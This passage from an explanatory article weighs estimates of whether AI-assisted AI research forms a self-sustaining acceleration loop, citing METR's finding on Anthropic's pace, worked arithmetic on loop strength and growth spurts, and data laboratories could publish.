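### Two other estimates of the loop

Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about self-sustaining acceleration. They use another measure of the return to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. They put r between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, a range that includes the value of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use.

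The two calculations differ mainly in how much AI contributes to research. Eth and Davidson imagine that AI does all of it, so doubling the quality of the software doubles the research effort. The second and third terms then multiply to 1, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues describes AI as an assistant. Those terms then multiply to 0.59, so progress would accelerate only if r were above about 1.7. A laboratory could therefore fall short of the condition today and meet it after full automation, even if research stayed equally hard.

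Naam (2026), a futurist and science-fiction author, is more sceptical in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. He uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues but estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a product between 0.1 and 0.2. He also argues that research takes exponentially more resources as ideas get harder to find, so laboratories may need better AI just to keep up their present pace.

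A product that low is plausible for at least two reasons. First, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity, but research also needs experiments. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and can partly replace experiments (a σ of 1), that gain raises research effort by a factor of only about 1.6. Over 16 points, this is about 3% per point, which lowers the product to 0.19.

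The second reason comes from a different way of estimating how research effort responds to capability. Cunningham and colleagues show that this response can be calculated from agents' share of research spending and a measure of how much better models improve agents' work. They put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3, which means that an extra ECI point helps as much as running about 16% to 35% more agents. If agents accounted for 10% of research spending, the response would be between 0.1 and 0.2. If the measure were 0.3, agents would need to account for just over half of all research spending to bring the response to 1.

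But the range of 0.15 to 0.3 relies on a 2023 study of how extra computation when a model is used can make up for less training. The range probably understates the value of better models, because many weak agents may never find a fault that one good agent would. Naam himself says that labs need to release better data, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

### What Anthropic's doubled pace adds

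Naam wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR found in November that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but the company was still adding chips, so the finding does not prove that acceleration has become self-sustaining.

A loop with a product below 1 can double the pace of progress while outside inputs keep growing. Suppose hiring and new chips alone would raise capability by 10 ECI points a year. With a product of 0.585, better models add about 5.9 points a year, those gains lead to another 3.4, and so on. The additions keep shrinking, so the pace settles at about 24 points a year, or 2.4 times the pace without the loop. In general, the loop multiplies the pace by 1 ÷ (1 − product).

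| Product | Eventual pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.59 | 2.4 times |
| 1 or more | The pace never settles and keeps rising |

METR's central guesses imply that AI multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.7. If that speedup lasted, the product would be about 0.4, well above Naam's range. If Anthropic's overall pace is only 1.3 times what it was, which METR also considers plausible, the product would be about 0.2.

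This calculation assumes that the pace has settled, so it can't produce a value above 1. If the pace is still rising, the loop may be stronger than this estimate. It could also be weaker, because adopting coding agents gives a laboratory a burst of extra research even if later models help no more than the first. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a breakthrough might have started Anthropic's speed-up but can't explain why it lasted, although Anthropic has kept most of METR's reasoning secret.

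If AI progress kept accelerating after hiring and chip purchases stopped, that would be better evidence that the acceleration sustains itself. According to thezvi, METR sees a significant risk of further acceleration because it found no clear bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns.

The 9% estimate used a fourfold gain, but it could instead use the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October. According to The Indian Express, the 12-fold gain was twice what they had reported for Mythos 5. If the two models were 4 ECI points apart, productivity rose by about 19% per point, above the 15% threshold. If they were 8 points apart, it rose by about 9% per point, the same as the earlier estimate.

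Neither result would mean much without better measurements of productivity. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR distrusted the staff votes partly because an individual's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

Other measures give lower figures. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. If capability rose by about 16 points in that time, the gain was less than 3% per point. Kwa's estimate that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output would give at least 4%. Both figures are below the 15% threshold and the 7% that would be enough if efficiency were improving tenfold every year.

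### Gains confined to tasks that are easy to check

The loop requires AI to get better at AI research, but not at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The condition for acceleration includes only the narrow capabilities, so AI's ability to improve algorithms could grow faster and faster while its progress in law or management stayed steady or slowed.

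Suppose a laboratory doubles the efficiency of its algorithms in 12 months, again in 9 and again in just under 7. Its models' coding ability improves at the same pace, but their score on a test of legal judgement rises by 8 points with the first doubling, 4 with the second and 2 with the third. The legal score's improvement therefore slows from 0.67 points a month to 0.44 and then 0.3, even though the algorithms are improving faster.

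AI progress could accelerate in some fields but not in law if further progress in law depended on expert data that better algorithms couldn't replace. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to include other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and software, so it would still affect the economy. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace applies to well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show whether the pace of progress on other tasks has also doubled.

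AI improvements could also stop making later ones easier if they were limited to work that is easy to check, such as making training code faster. AI's contribution to research would then eventually level off, because research also involves work that is much harder to check, such as choosing a promising new model design. AI might also bring in too little revenue to pay for more chips, since many customers want help with work that is hard to check.

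However, narrow progress can lead to broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that discovers how to learn from far less data while trying to raise a benchmark score. Other models could use that method in fields where data is scarce, such as law.

### Spurts that run out

AI may speed up one part of model development much more than another. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them.

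| Efficiency of the process AI improves | Efficiency of training as a whole | That process's share of the remaining compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (before AI) | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |

At first, a 1% improvement in this process makes training as a whole about 0.5% more efficient. After a hundredfold improvement, another 1% makes training only about 0.01% more efficient. By then, better training algorithms no longer produce noticeably more capable models, so the loop weakens and the acceleration ends. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and consider such spurts likely.

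AI could start another spurt by learning to improve the second process. A laboratory might go through several spurts separated by slower periods, and anyone who measured its pace during a spurt would overestimate its long-run speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run more efficiently, and to help less with designing new networks. METR's measurements of Anthropic cover only about a year of faster progress, which is too short to distinguish a spurt from a lasting acceleration.

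A better algorithm does not improve the AI systems doing the research until a laboratory has used it to train a new model, but in the equations behind the feedback condition, the improvement is immediate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that the training delay makes the most extreme outcome, infinite capability in finite time, harder to reach than economists' models suggest.

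Suppose each generation of AI takes two months to build. If every generation is twice as capable as the last, growth is exponential. If the first is 2 times as capable as its predecessor, the second 4 times and the third 16 times, growth is faster than exponential, but capability is still finite on any given date. For capability to become infinite, infinitely many generations would have to fit into a limited time. If the first took two months, the second one month, the third half a month and so on, they would all fit into four months. Real training runs and experiments can't keep shrinking toward zero, but progress could still be extremely fast.

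### What laboratories would have to publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that AI companies could release to improve these estimates.

| Part of the condition | What is public now | What a laboratory could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Efficiency estimates that rely on uncertain training compute since 2024, and staff counts that don't separate out researchers | Training compute for recent models, and yearly research spending on people, experiments and agents |
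| Response of research effort to capability | Surveys, code counts and tests on isolated problems | Trials with different models, and the share of technical advances that AI produced |
| Response of capability to efficiency | Benchmark scores compared with estimated training compute | Efficiency gains at several model sizes, and the compute used in post-training |

The share of a laboratory's research spending that goes to AI agents may be the easiest missing figure to obtain. If it were 2%, the feedback from one improvement to the next would probably still be weak. A share of 40% and rising would mean that agents were already a major part of research, although the laboratory could also be using them wastefully.

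Productivity is harder to measure. A laboratory could randomly give some teams a newer model and others an older one, then compare how much useful research they produced. The effect of a one-point difference between the models would probably be too small to detect. With a ten-point difference, the teams with the newer model would be about 4 times as productive if each point raised productivity by 15%, and about 2.4 times as productive if each point raised it by 9%. A trial might distinguish these two rates, but it would have to run long enough to count useful discoveries as well as finished tasks, and some teams would have to use a much weaker model throughout.

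Anthropic already has some of this information and showed it to METR. McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, argued that the details could help other companies go faster. That is a stronger reason to withhold the methods than to withhold yearly totals, although rivals could use even the totals to decide how much to spend on agents.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest tracking the product of the three terms over time and estimating when it might pass 1. Even if the estimates were all too high or all too low by a similar amount, a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 then 0.8 in successive years would show that the loop was getting stronger before progress became self-sustaining.
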